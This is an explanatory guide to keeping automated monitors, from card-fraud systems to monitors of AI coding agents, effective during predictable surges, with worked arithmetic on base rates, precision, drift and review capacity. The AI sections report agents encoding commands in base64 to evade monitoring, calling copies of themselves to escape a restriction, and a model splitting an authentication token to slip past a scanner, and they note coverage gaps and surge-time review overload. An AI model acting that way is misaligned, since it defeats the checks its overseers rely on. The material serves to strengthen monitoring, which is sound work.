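# Keeping automated monitors reliable through predictable surges in activity

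## What a monitor does and why a surge breaks it

An automated monitor scores each unit of activity for how suspicious it is, and stops the most suspicious cases or sends them to people. Banks use monitors on card payments, and security teams use them on network traffic. AI developers now use them on the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out whole tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. All these settings produce far more activity than people can read, and nearly all of it is harmless.

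The activity a monitor watches often follows the calendar. Card payments climb before Christmas, and the use of AI agents can jump when a company launches a product. A surge is a rise like these whose date the operator knows in advance. Knowing the date leaves time to prepare, but operators tune a monitor on ordinary days, and a surge changes several of the quantities that tuning depends on at once. The monitor can then work exactly as designed while nobody reads most of the harmful cases it flags.

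### From activity to response

A monitor is one part of a chain. It scores some share of incoming activity, which is its coverage. Anything outside the coverage can't raise an alert. The operator sets a threshold, and a case that scores above it becomes an alert. Alerts wait in a queue until a reviewer examines them and decides whether each case was harmful. If it was, somebody responds, for example by blocking a card or shutting down an agent. For AI agents, each case is a session, meaning one complete run of an agent on a task, so a session with five suspicious steps counts as one alert.

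*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a complete monitoring system, modelled on the one their industrial partner uses. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card, and for online purchases it has a few milliseconds to do so. Simple if-then rules then refuse plainly fraudulent requests. If a payment passes both stages, it goes through, and the system adds facts about the cardholder's habits, such as average spending and the location of recent purchases. It then scores the payment with rules written by investigators and with a statistical model. An investigator's rule might give a score of 0.95 to a purchase made on a different continent from the last one, less than an hour later. High scores trigger alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders, label each payment genuine or fraudulent, and block any card that a thief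 has used. The operator uses these labels to retrain the statistical model, usually at the end of the day.

Investigators limit how many alerts this chain can handle. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed in their experiments, with their partner's agreement, that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger of their two datasets averages about 185,000 payments a day. Review capacity is the number of alerts that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. It depends on how many trained people are at work, so it does not grow when customers are more active.

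In their mathematics, the same researchers define each day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number investigators can check in a day, so the queue never overflows. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. A live system raises alerts while payments are coming in and cannot wait until the end of the day to rank them all, so it has to compare each payment with a threshold chosen beforehand. The number of alerts then depends on which payments arrive, while review capacity stays the same, and much of the trouble in a surge comes from that mismatch.

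### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

The refusal rules in the fraud system act before any money moves, and the investigators act after. This timing determines how much harm a false alarm does. A rule that blocks wrongly turns away an honest customer in the middle of a purchase, which is why Dal Pozzolo and colleagues want blocking rules to be very precise as well as fast. A mistaken alert after the event takes up some of an investigator's time and perhaps a puzzled cardholder's. The later stage can therefore use a lower threshold for suspicion, and it has more information to draw on. However, the first fraudulent payment has already gone through by then.

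AI developers use both arrangements. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a blocking monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. An action that would cross the sandbox's boundary goes to a separate AI agent, which approves or denies it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the older arrangement, all 720 would have interrupted a person. Trębacz and colleagues saw these interruptions as a security problem, because frustrated users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules. People may turn off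 a blocking monitor that raises too many false alarms.

Some monitors fall between the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows an entire long-running session and can pause it. The user then reviews the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false. One reason for following the whole session was an incident in which each of an AI model's steps could pass on its own, and only the sequence revealed their purpose. After a scanner blocked the model's first attempt to use an authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it only when the program ran, so that the scanner would not find the complete token.

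A surge affects monitors that block activity differently from those that flag it for later review. If activity triples and a blocking monitor's error rate stays the same, it wrongly blocks three times as many actions, but the typical user notices no change because the share of actions wrongly blocked is the same. With later review, the same few reviewers must handle all the extra false alarms.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

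*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a monitor that reviews sessions afterwards. It looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the people in charge intend, in the coding agents OpenAI's own staff use. The monitor is a language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, with access to the full record of a session: the material the agent was working from, the commands it ran, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from bespoke or local set-ups. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts.

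That comes to roughly seven moderate alerts a day, from fewer than one session in 10,000. A small team could read that many carefully. The behaviour OpenAI found included agents encoding commands in base64, which rewrites data as ordinary characters, to get round monitoring, and agents calling other copies of themselves to escape a restriction. It had found no sabotage or scheming.

A count of alerts doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but this is only partly reassuring, because the cases a busy employee happens to notice are probably among the easier ones. Seven a day is also an average over five months, which can hide a very bad week.

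The coverage figure depends on which traffic one counts. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that outside evaluators put the share of agent activity eligible for monitoring at between 75% and 94% for OpenAI's strongest models, and at 99.2% for internal Codex agents. The system has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, lists four automated layers that run before people respond: activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal signals, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

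### Four measures

Whether a chain like this copes on a given day comes down to a handful of numbers. Take an invented company whose agents complete 1,000,000 sessions on an ordinary day, 20 of them harmful. (All the figures for this company are made up; they are round so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.)

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. Here it is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

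The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that become alerts. The company's monitor has a detection rate of 80%, so 16 of the 20 harmful sessions become alerts and 4 do not. Machine-learning papers usually call this recall, or the true positive rate.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that become alerts. Even a rate of 0.02% produces about 200 false alerts across 999,980 harmless sessions.

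The *precision* is the share of alerts that flag something harmful. The monitor raises 216 alerts, of which 16 are real, so the precision is 7.4%.

The company's reviewers can examine 250 alerts a day. On an ordinary day, they review all 216 alerts and have capacity for 34 more. Assuming they recognise every case of harm they see, they catch 16 harmful sessions.

Precision follows from the other three numbers. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

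precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*).

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. When harm is very rare, *b·d* is tiny and even a small *f* outweighs it. For half of the company's alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0016%, or one harmless session in 62,500, which is less than a twelfth of the monitor's present rate.

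Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in their survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, make a related point. The detection rate is the proportion of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless cases it flags, so neither changes when only the balance between the two groups changes. Precision, the proportion of flagged cases that are harmful, does change. A monitor can therefore look excellent on a chart of detection rate against false-alarm rate and still send reviewers more false alarms than they can handle.

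Fraud teams have an easier task than the invented company because what they look for is more common. In the data of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, fraud makes up about 0.2% of payments, a base rate a hundred times higher than the company's. Their best classifiers averaged between 35 and 39 fraudulent cards in every 100 that investigators checked. They also warn against treating precision as a direct measure of performance. Suppose investigators check 100 cards on a day when only 50 cards are fraudulent. A perfect system would reach a precision of 50%, and one that finds 40 of the 50 would score 40%. A drop in precision may therefore mean that the monitor got worse or that there was less to find.

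### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a monitor checks, or in what distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones. The harmless cases can start to look different, the share of harmful cases can rise or fall, and the harmful cases can start to look different. Any of these changes can happen without the others, and each shows up in a different measure.

Nearly all activity is harmless, so a change in the mix of cases is mostly a change in harmless activity. In the standard example, given by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, cardholders buy more during holidays than in the rest of the year, and they also buy differently. A gift sent to a new address abroad is unusual for the cardholder but legitimate. Such changes raise the false-alarm rate disproportionately, because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the harmless scores. If those scores followed a bell curve,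 a threshold that only 0.02% of them exceed would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by less than a fifth of a standard deviation would then double the false-alarm rate, and somebody looking at average scores might not notice so small a change.

The base rate can change even if every type of case looks the same as before. Precision then changes, but the detection rate and false-alarm rate do not. This happened in the fraud data for 2014 and 2015. The number of fraudulent cards peaked in February 2015, and so did the precision of every classifier plotted. In October 2014, when fraudulent cards were fewest, precision was low for all of them. In a surge, the base rate can fall because harmless activity grows while the number of harmful cases stays the same.

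The harmful cases themselves also change. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe fraudsters constantly dropping tactics that no longer work and exploiting weaknesses in new technology. This lowers the detection rate, and it is the hardest of the changes to notice. Extra false alarms become a nuisance within hours, but harmful cases that have stopped looking suspicious produce fewer alerts, which is easy to mistake for a drop in harmful activity.

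Fraud teams have dealt with all of these problems for decades. Their customers' habits change with the seasons, fraudsters adapt to make money, and the volume of payments is large enough for the effects to show. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a classifier trained once with one retrained daily on a moving window of payments. Per 100 cards checked, the classifier trained once found an average of 20 fraudulent cards in the 2013 data, and the retrained one found 24. In the longer 2014–2015 dataset, the averages were 23 and 24. Both datasets include a Christmas season. Averaged over months, drift therefore reduced detection modestly, but the reduction could have been much larger on particular days.

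Fraud teams also eventually learn about many of the payments their monitor missed, because cardholders usually complain when they find a strange payment on a statement. This can take weeks, and the wait for reliable knowledge of what was harmful is called the label delay. Operators of AI monitors mostly lack this advantage. Nobody receives a monthly statement of what an AI agent did, so if a harmful session raises no alert, there may never be a complaint to reveal it.

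### The same company in a surge

Suppose the invented company launches a product and sessions rise to 3,000,000 in a day. The number of harmful sessions stays at 20, and the monitor still flags 80% of them, but the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.04%. This would happen if the original million sessions still triggered false alarms at 0.02% and the two million new ones, from unfamiliar users with unfamiliar tasks, did so at only 0.05%.

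The monitor now raises 1,216 alerts, of which 1,200 are false and 16 are true, for a team that can examine 250. If the reviewers work through the queue in an order unrelated to harm, the 250 they examine are roughly a random sample. They see about a fifth of the alerts and so, on average, a little over 3 of the 16 harmful ones. On about one such day in forty, they would catch none.

The table shows the effect of volume separately from the effect of the false-alarm rate. The last row gives averages for a random sample of 250 alerts where there are more than 250.

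| | Ordinary day | Only volume triples | Only the false-alarm rate doubles | Surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Alerts | 216 | 616 | 416 | 1,216 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Share of alerts reviewed | 100% | 41% | 60% | 21% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 16 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

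Tripling the harmless volume or doubling the false-alarm rate would be hard to handle alone. Together they produce six times as many false alarms, because the number of false alarms is the harmless volume multiplied by the rate. An operator who had planned only for triple the volume would expect 616 alerts and get almost twice as many.

The monitor flags 16 of 20 harmful sessions on both days, so a dashboard that tracked only its detection rate would show nothing wrong. But the end-to-end detection rate, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags and a reviewer recognises as harmful, falls from 80% to about 16%. Of the 17 or so harmful sessions that nobody catches, 4 were never flagged and the other 13 were flagged but are still waiting in the queue.

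If the team saved the 966 unread alerts from one day of the surge until after the launch, it would need about four weeks to clear them, because on an ordinary day it can review only 34 alerts beyond the new ones. A reviewer who learns of a stolen card or a leaked password four weeks late can do little more than record the loss.

These assumptions understate the company's problem in some ways. They assume that harmful sessions are no more numerous and no better disguised than before the surge. They also assume that a reviewer who finds one real case in every 76 alerts stays as alert as one who finds one in every 14. That is doubtful because of alert fatigue, the decline in attention when alerts are many and mostly false. But the assumptions also overstate the problem by having reviewers pick alerts at random, when starting with the highest scores would work better. How much better depends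 on how well the scores still separate harmful sessions from harmless ones near the top of the list, and scores tuned on ordinary days may separate them less well in a surge.

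## Forecasting a surge and what will change with it

The invented company's launch tripled its sessions but produced six times the usual false alarms. An operator therefore has to forecast what kinds of activity will arrive as well as how much. The work has four steps:

1. List the dated events that could raise or change activity.
2. Forecast the volume for each date, with a range.
3. Forecast the mix of cases, such as the share that will come from new users.
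4. Go through the signals the monitor relies on, and ask which will change meaning on the day. A signal is any fact that raises or lowers a case's score, such as a delivery to a new address.

The list starts with public holidays, school terms and the operator's own plans. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) drew on fraud detection at Microsoft and noted that promotions, advertising and new products can abruptly change how honest customers behave, so the marketing team is a good source of dates. Other companies' launches belong on the list too, since a popular new AI agent can change the traffic of unrelated shops.

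### A simple seasonal forecast

A seasonal forecast splits past activity into a few parts and recombines them for a future date. One common version is:

volume = (level + trend) × weekday effect × time-of-year effect × event effect

The level is the current daily average, with weekly and yearly patterns removed. The trend is the growth expected by the forecast date. The other parts are ratios. For example, a weekday effect of 1.25 for Tuesdays means Tuesdays are 25% busier than the average day.

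Suppose the invented company is four weeks from a launch on a Tuesday in August. Its level is 920,000 sessions a day and grows by 20,000 a week, so it will reach 1,000,000 by the launch. Tuesdays are 25% busier than average and August is 20% quieter, so an ordinary Tuesday in August would bring 1,000,000 × 1.25 × 0.80 = 1,000,000 sessions. If launches typically triple the volume, the forecast is 3,000,000 sessions.

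All these parts come from past daily counts. To find an event effect, the operator divides the count on a past event day by what the rest of the formula gives for that date. The operator should leave event days out when calculating the other parts. Otherwise a launch last month would raise the level, and the forecast would partly count the launch effect twice. The time-of-year effect needs several years of data, because the operator can't distinguish a seasonal rise from ordinary growth with only one year.

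The best check is to hide the most recent peak and forecast it using only the data available a month beforehand. The size of the error gives a first estimate of how wide the forecast range should be.

Forecasts can be very good when there are many past seasons to learn from. Adobe projected that shoppers would spend $15.1 billion online on Cyber Monday, about 3% less than the total reported in its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Visits to shops through links in AI services rose 91% on the year before. Adobe had forecast a rise of 88%, according to *Familiar Fraud Tactics Expected to Arrive Through AI-Driven Traffic This Holiday Season* (2026) from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retailers.

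Neither figure is a count of payments, which is what a card monitor would need. A daily total also doesn't show the busiest hours. Between 8 and 10 pm on Cyber Monday, shoppers spent about $17.5 million a minute, roughly 60% above the day's average. Reviewers work in shifts, so an operator needs an hourly forecast as well.

### When only one or two past peaks exist

Suppose the company has launched only two products before. One doubled the volume and the other multiplied it by 4.5. The usual average for ratios is the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 4.5, which is 3. The textbook 80% prediction interval, calculated on the logarithms of the two ratios, runs from about 0.35 to 26 times normal volume. That range is too wide for planning staffing, but it fairly reflects how little we can learn from two launches.

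If an operator has records of two past launches, and the next is equally likely to rank first, second or third among the three, it has a one-in-three chance of producing the largest peak. With only one past launch, the chance is one in two. An operator who prepares for the largest peak so far should therefore also have a plan for a larger one.

Waiting lists, early sign-ups and similar launches by others give some warning of a surge and can help narrow the forecast range. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can browse and buy, in the US on September 8, 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports the security company HUMAN's measurements of AI agents' requests to the websites it protects. In October these requests were 2.6 times their September level and about eight times their August level. Muse's share rose from about 40% in September to 59% in October,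 so Muse accounted for roughly 70% of October's growth.

That launch effect built up over weeks, so a single multiplier for launch day would have missed most of it. An operator may need a separate event effect for each of the following weeks. The operator can then use early counts to correct the forecast. If the first few hours bring 50% more sessions than expected for that time of day, the forecast for the rest of the day is probably too low as well.

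### Forecasting the mix of cases

The next step is to divide the expected volume into groups that the monitor treats differently. New and existing users are a good place to start. *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 study of conversations with AI systems, supports this choice. It attributes population-level changes among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to differences between people who started at different times, not to changes in individual users' habits.

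A surge can bring many newcomers at once. On Black Friday 2026, one in three shoppers who used an AI agent was doing so for the first time, according to data from the payments company Stripe reported in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026).

For the invented company, we again assume false-alarm rates of 0.02% for the usual million sessions and 0.05% for the additional ones. Its two past launches provide the low and high cases.

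| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event effect | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Sessions | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,500,000 |
| False alarms from the usual sessions | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| False alarms from the additional sessions | 500 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| All false alarms | 700 | 1,200 | 1,950 |

In the high case, 4.5 times as many sessions produce almost ten times as many false alarms. Even the low case produces far more than the 250 alerts a day that the reviewers can examine.

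The company can estimate newcomers' 0.05% false-alarm rate before the launch, because some users are new on any day. Harm is so rare that most flagged sessions are false alarms, so the share of newcomers' sessions that the monitor flags is close to that rate. People who arrive for a launch may differ from those who arrive in a quiet week, which is a reason to widen the range.

### Measuring how different two days are

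An operator can also test which past days resemble each other. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) did this for Belgian cards used in shops between March 1 and May 31, 2015. They reasoned that people must have bought differently on two days if a classifier can identify which day a payment came from, and that the days are alike if it does no better than chance.

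For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained each forest of 100 trees on 20,000 payments from each of the two days, then tested whether it could assign another 5,000 from each day to the right date. The data described the cardholder (age, gender and bank), the payment (including its amount and whether it was contactless) and the terminal (its country and type of merchant).

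Lucas and colleagues scored each forest with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A forest that sorted 75% of each day's payments correctly would score 0.5. They used these scores as distances between days, then had a clustering algorithm group the days that were hard to tell apart. The average distance between clusters fell sharply up to four clusters, so they settled on four:

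| Group | Days in it |
|---|---|
| Working days | Most Mondays to Thursdays outside the school holidays, and two Fridays |
| End of the week | All Saturdays, nine of the 13 Fridays, and the days before Labour Day and Ascension Day |
| Shops mostly closed | All Sundays, Easter Monday, Labour Day, Ascension Day and Pentecost Monday |
| School holidays | Most weekdays of the Easter school holidays |

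The algorithm was not given a calendar, but its groups match the Belgian calendar almost exactly. They also show that on two days before public holidays, Thursday, April 30, and Wednesday, May 13, people shopped as they did at the end of a week. A list of dated events should therefore include the day before each holiday.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether knowing the type of day helps to detect fraud. They trained a fraud classifier on seven days of payments, skipped a week to allow for label delay, and tested it on the following seven days. They did this for five test weeks, with and without the type of day as an input. Their main measure was the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

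| Test week in 2015 | Without type of day | With type of day |
|---|---|---|
| March 16–22 | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| March 23–29 | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| March 30–April 5 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| April 6–12 | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| April 13–19 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.204 |

The average gain is about 2.5%, and detection got worse in two of the five weeks. A second measure, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, rose from 0.946 to 0.949. Results varied so much between weeks that a gain this small over five tests could be due to chance. Lucas and colleagues add that the gain might disappear if the classifier had better information about each cardholder's past behaviour.

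The design also made the extra input unlikely to help, because none of the five training weeks included a day from the school-holiday group. The classifier therefore could not learn what fraud looks like on such days. An operator who trains a monitor on the weeks just before a peak has the same problem, because labelling the day as a peak does nothing unless the training data contain earlier peaks.

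The payments are now more than eleven years old, and they cover neither online shopping nor a Christmas season. The method for comparing days is still useful, partly because it doesn't require labels showing which payments were fraudulent, so an operator can run it on last year's peak without waiting for them. The operator should compare the peak with an ordinary day that falls on the same weekday, and compare two ordinary days with each other to see how much difference is normal. Dates, serial numbers and software versions have to be removed first, because they would reveal which day each record came from. A random forest can also rank its inputs by importance, and the highest-ranked are good candidates for the list of signals to check.

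### Signals that change meaning

On big sale days, honest shoppers do many things that fraud monitors treat as suspicious. About Fraud's *Fraud Screening for Retailers*, an undated guide for online shops, gives several examples. More customers are new to the shop, and a large first purchase is normally a warning sign. Shoppers return to the same shop several times in a day because they have thought of another gift or the site crashed before they could pay. They also spread their purchases over several cards to get round credit limits, which can look like a thief working through stolen card numbers.

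The value of a signal depends on how much more common it is in harmful cases than in harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of fraudulent visits to a shop involve several cards, compared with 1% of honest visits. The signal is 30 times as common in fraud. If the figure for honest visits rises to 6% on Black Friday and the figure for fraud stays at 30%, the signal is only five times as common in fraud. A monitor that keeps the old weighting overstates the evidence sixfold.

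The errors multiply when signals occur together. One honest person with a long gift list could easily set off three signals. If a monitor treats them as independent evidence and overstates each threefold, it overstates their combined strength 27-fold.

Operators can measure much of this in advance. Because nearly all activity is harmless, a signal's frequency in all traffic is close to its frequency in harmless traffic. Operators therefore only need to count how often each signal occurred on the last peak day and on an ordinary day, then sort the signals by how much they increased, since those that increased most need attention first.

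The goods people buy also change. Adobe found that online sales of personal hygiene products on Cyber Monday 2026 were 320% above their October average. The most expensive goods' share of electronics units sold rose by 67%. A rule that treats costly electronics as suspicious would therefore flag more honest purchases just when the shop is busiest.

A sale should affect some signals less, such as purchases on two continents within an hour, because it doesn't change how fast people can travel. About Fraud recommends training on data from similar past peaks and testing the result before the sale begins. That works only if the next peak resembles the earlier ones, which was less true than usual in 2026.

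### AI shopping agents in the 2026 season

News reports about AI and shopping in late 2026 mixed several quantities. One is visits by people who click a link in an AI service. Adobe measured a 91% rise in these on Cyber Monday, while *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) gives a figure of 123% from the software company Salesforce. Another is visits by AI agents themselves. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that these quadrupled month over month on the shopping platform commercetools during the week of Black Friday.

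A third quantity, purchases completed by agents, is still small. Agents made less than 1% of transactions, according to International Business Times. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million of orders by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in total payments over the same period in 2025. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites figures showing that only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions, although 54% had used it for some shopping task.

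A fraud team could therefore almost have ignored AI agents when forecasting the number of payments, but not when checking its signals. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that, across the fraud-prevention company's own network of shops, orders placed by agents ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, so last year's peak contained almost no examples to learn from. Agents' orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

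The agents had also changed how they buy. Some use a commerce protocol, a channel through which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout. Others use the shop's ordinary web pages as a person would. The share of agents' orders placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Total orders by agents grew about 16-fold over nearly the same period. These figures imply that orders through ordinary pages grew about 85-fold, and orders through protocols less than fourfold. A shop that based its preparations on early September would have prepared mainly for protocol orders, although most orders by agents in late November came through ordinary pages.

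Agents that use ordinary pages look like the bots that many shops block. Forter advises shops not to block all automated browsers, because that would turn away real customers on the busiest days. Forter sells an alternative, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the problem is real. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs had no verified identity.

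Attackers exploit the confusion. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots posing as AI agents visited one marketplace 414,210 times to try out stolen passwords. Meanwhile, a genuine agent passed itself off as an ordinary desktop browser. Knowing whether a visitor is automated is therefore much less useful than it used to be for judging whether it is harmful. RH-ISAC recommends that shops classify agents' traffic and log it separately before the peak. This would also give them a record to forecast from next year.

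### Measured cycles in the use of AI systems

People who monitor AI systems have less history to work with than fraud teams do. The largest record here, *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests to a platform that runs AI models. About 315,000 users sent them between April 2025 and April 2026. Throughout the year, traffic was highest on weekdays and in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time.

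Other data show a similar daily pattern. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host AI models, reports a daily low at 6–8 am and a peak at 3–4 pm. *ServeGen* (2025) also describes afternoon peaks and early-morning lows.

Usage patterns differ even among educational tools, so an operator shouldn't copy another system's pattern. One university's AI tutor was busiest at around 11 am and on Tuesdays, according to *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026). *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) reports heavy use from 6 pm to 1 am in computer science courses. Use there typically peaked before midterm and final exams and fell during the autumn break. A physics chatbot described in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) received 92 requests on the day of an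 exam, its busiest day of September 2024. That is a tiny sample, but the exam date was in the course timetable.

Longer patterns are less clear. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, then declined into early 2026. One year of data is not enough to show whether this is a yearly cycle or whether the platform grew and then lost business.

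The mix of requests also changed over the year. Inputs grew longer and outputs shorter, and the number of models in use each day rose from under 100 to more than 400 before falling back. The same number of requests can therefore require a different amount of work, including from a monitor that has to read every session in full.

Total traffic is also easier to forecast than its parts. *Prism* (2025) examined requests to individual models on several platforms and found the rate at any given time highly unpredictable. For many models, the standard deviation of the request rate was larger than its average. An operator with a separate monitor for each model or customer therefore needs much wider ranges than one who watches the total. *FineServe* (2026) found bursts of requests even at the millisecond scale. These bursts matter for a monitor that must approve actions before they happen, but hardly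 at all for people who review alerts later.

These studies cover public platforms and classrooms, not AI agents working inside a company. Use of coding agents plausibly falls at Christmas, rises before deadlines and jumps when a better model comes out, but these are guesses, and OpenAI's five-month totals for its internal coding agents can't confirm them. A company can check for these patterns in its own logs by charting the number of sessions by hour and weekday, with holidays and model releases marked.

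The company also largely has to guess how a launch will change the signals in an AI monitor. New users will probably give agents unfamiliar tasks, and a new model may use tools that the old one rarely used. If so, a first use of a tool would become a weaker warning sign, while disguising a command to get past a scanner would remain a strong one. The company could test this before launch by giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing how often each signal occurs in their sessions and in everyone else's.

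## Whether attackers time their actions to peaks

The forecast for the invented company's launch used the ordinary-day figure of 20 harmful sessions. But attackers can predict busy days and holidays as easily as an operator can, and they have two reasons to plan around them. On a busy day, an attack may go unnoticed among unusual but harmless activity. At night or on a public holiday, few people may be at work to respond. These reasons often favour different dates. A Tuesday launch, for example, brings heavy traffic while the full team is at work, whereas traffic is light and few staff are working in the early hours of a Sunday.

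### Number, share and chance of success

A claim that attacks "rise" at a peak could mean that there are more of them, that they make up a larger share of activity, or that each is more likely to succeed. Suppose attackers target the company's launch, and harmful sessions double from 20 to 40 while total sessions triple from 1,000,000 to 3,000,000. The harmful share then falls by a third, from 20 per million sessions to about 13.

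But each attack is more likely to succeed during the surge. With the surge's false-alarm rate and the usual 250 reviews, the monitor and reviewers together catch only 6 or 7 of the 40 attacks. The share of attacks that go uncaught rises from 20% to 84%, and the number rises from 4 to about 34. An operator who looked only at the harmful share would think the launch was safer than an ordinary day.

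*Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-Commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods* (2025) reports that attacks on online shops were more frequent and more severe in the second and fourth quarters, which include mid-year promotions and the Christmas season. This fits the idea that attackers exploit busy periods, but the study also suggests that more users and purchases could produce more successful attacks even if attackers were no more active than usual. Distinguishing between these explanations requires counts of attempted attacks and of all activity for the same dates, and few companies publish both.

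### Fraud during the holiday sales

The longest public record comes from TransUnion, a credit-reference company that also sells fraud prevention. It reports the share of attempted online purchases between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday that shops suspected were fraudulent. TransUnion (2024) put the worldwide share at 4.6% in 2024, down from 6.0% in 2023. But TransUnion's *Suspected Digital Shopping Fraud in the U.S. Up 12% During Cyber Five* (2023) had put the 2023 figure at only 3.6%, which would make 2024 a rise.

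TransUnion changed its definition between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it counted purchases that a shop refused because of signs of fraud or judged fraudulent after a manual review. In 2024 it added purchases that broke a company's policies, which probably explains much of the jump from 3.6% to 6.0%.

An earlier change of definition had an even larger effect. TransUnion's *Suspected E-Commerce Fraud Attempt Rates Between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday Increase 25%* (2021) put the US share of suspected fraud at 19.66% for the holiday period, compared with 15.73% earlier in the year. It counted every purchase that a shop refused or reviewed, even if reviewers then cleared it. Two years later, TransUnion used a narrower definition and reported 2.2% for the same days and 4.0% for 2021 as a whole, which made the holiday rate almost half lower instead of a quarter higher.

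The table shows the US figures as TransUnion published them at different times. The main figure is the share from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. The figure in brackets, where TransUnion gave one, covers either the earlier part of the same year or the whole year.

| Holiday season | Published that year (2021, 2022) | Published in 2023 | Published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.7% (15.7%) | 2.2% (4.0%) | – |
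| 2022 | 18% | 2.1% (3.5%) | 3.1% (5.5%) |
| 2023 | – | 2.4% (4.0%) | 5.8% (6.6%) |
| 2024 | – | – | 4.2% (7.1%) |

If similar shops supplied both sets of figures for 2021, most of the purchases in the older count were genuine ones that shops had stopped to check, and the holiday rise was mainly a rise in false alarms. The invented company could make the same mistake if it published its alerts as "suspected harm". Its alerts rose from 216 to 1,216 in the surge while harmful sessions stayed at 20, so it would report that the number had risen more than fivefold and the share had nearly doubled.

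TransUnion's counts of attempts per day vary even more than its shares. *Suspected digital holiday shopping fraud in U.S. increases 127%* (2022) reports that the count during the 2022 holiday period was 127% higher than in the rest of that year in the US and 82% higher worldwide. In 2023 the US holiday count was 12% above the rest of the year, while the worldwide count was 50% below it. In 2024 the worldwide count was 5.9% below the rest of the year.

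Individual countries can also go against the worldwide trend. Canada's share rose from 1.7% to 2.6% between the 2023 and 2024 holiday periods, according to TransUnion (2024), while the worldwide share fell. In Britain, the daily count in the 2023 holiday period was more than double the count for the rest of the year. However, a TransUnion manager quoted in TransUnion's *Suspected Fraudulent E-commerce Transactions 117% Higher in the UK During the Holidays* (2023) said retailers may simply have applied stricter rules.

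The same day can rank lowest by number of suspected fraud attempts and highest by their share of transactions. Thanksgiving had only 12% of the suspected attempts in the 2022 period, the least of the five days, while Black Friday had 26%. Yet TransUnion later reported that Thanksgiving had the highest percentage of transactions suspected to be fraudulent that year, presumably because fewer honest people were shopping.

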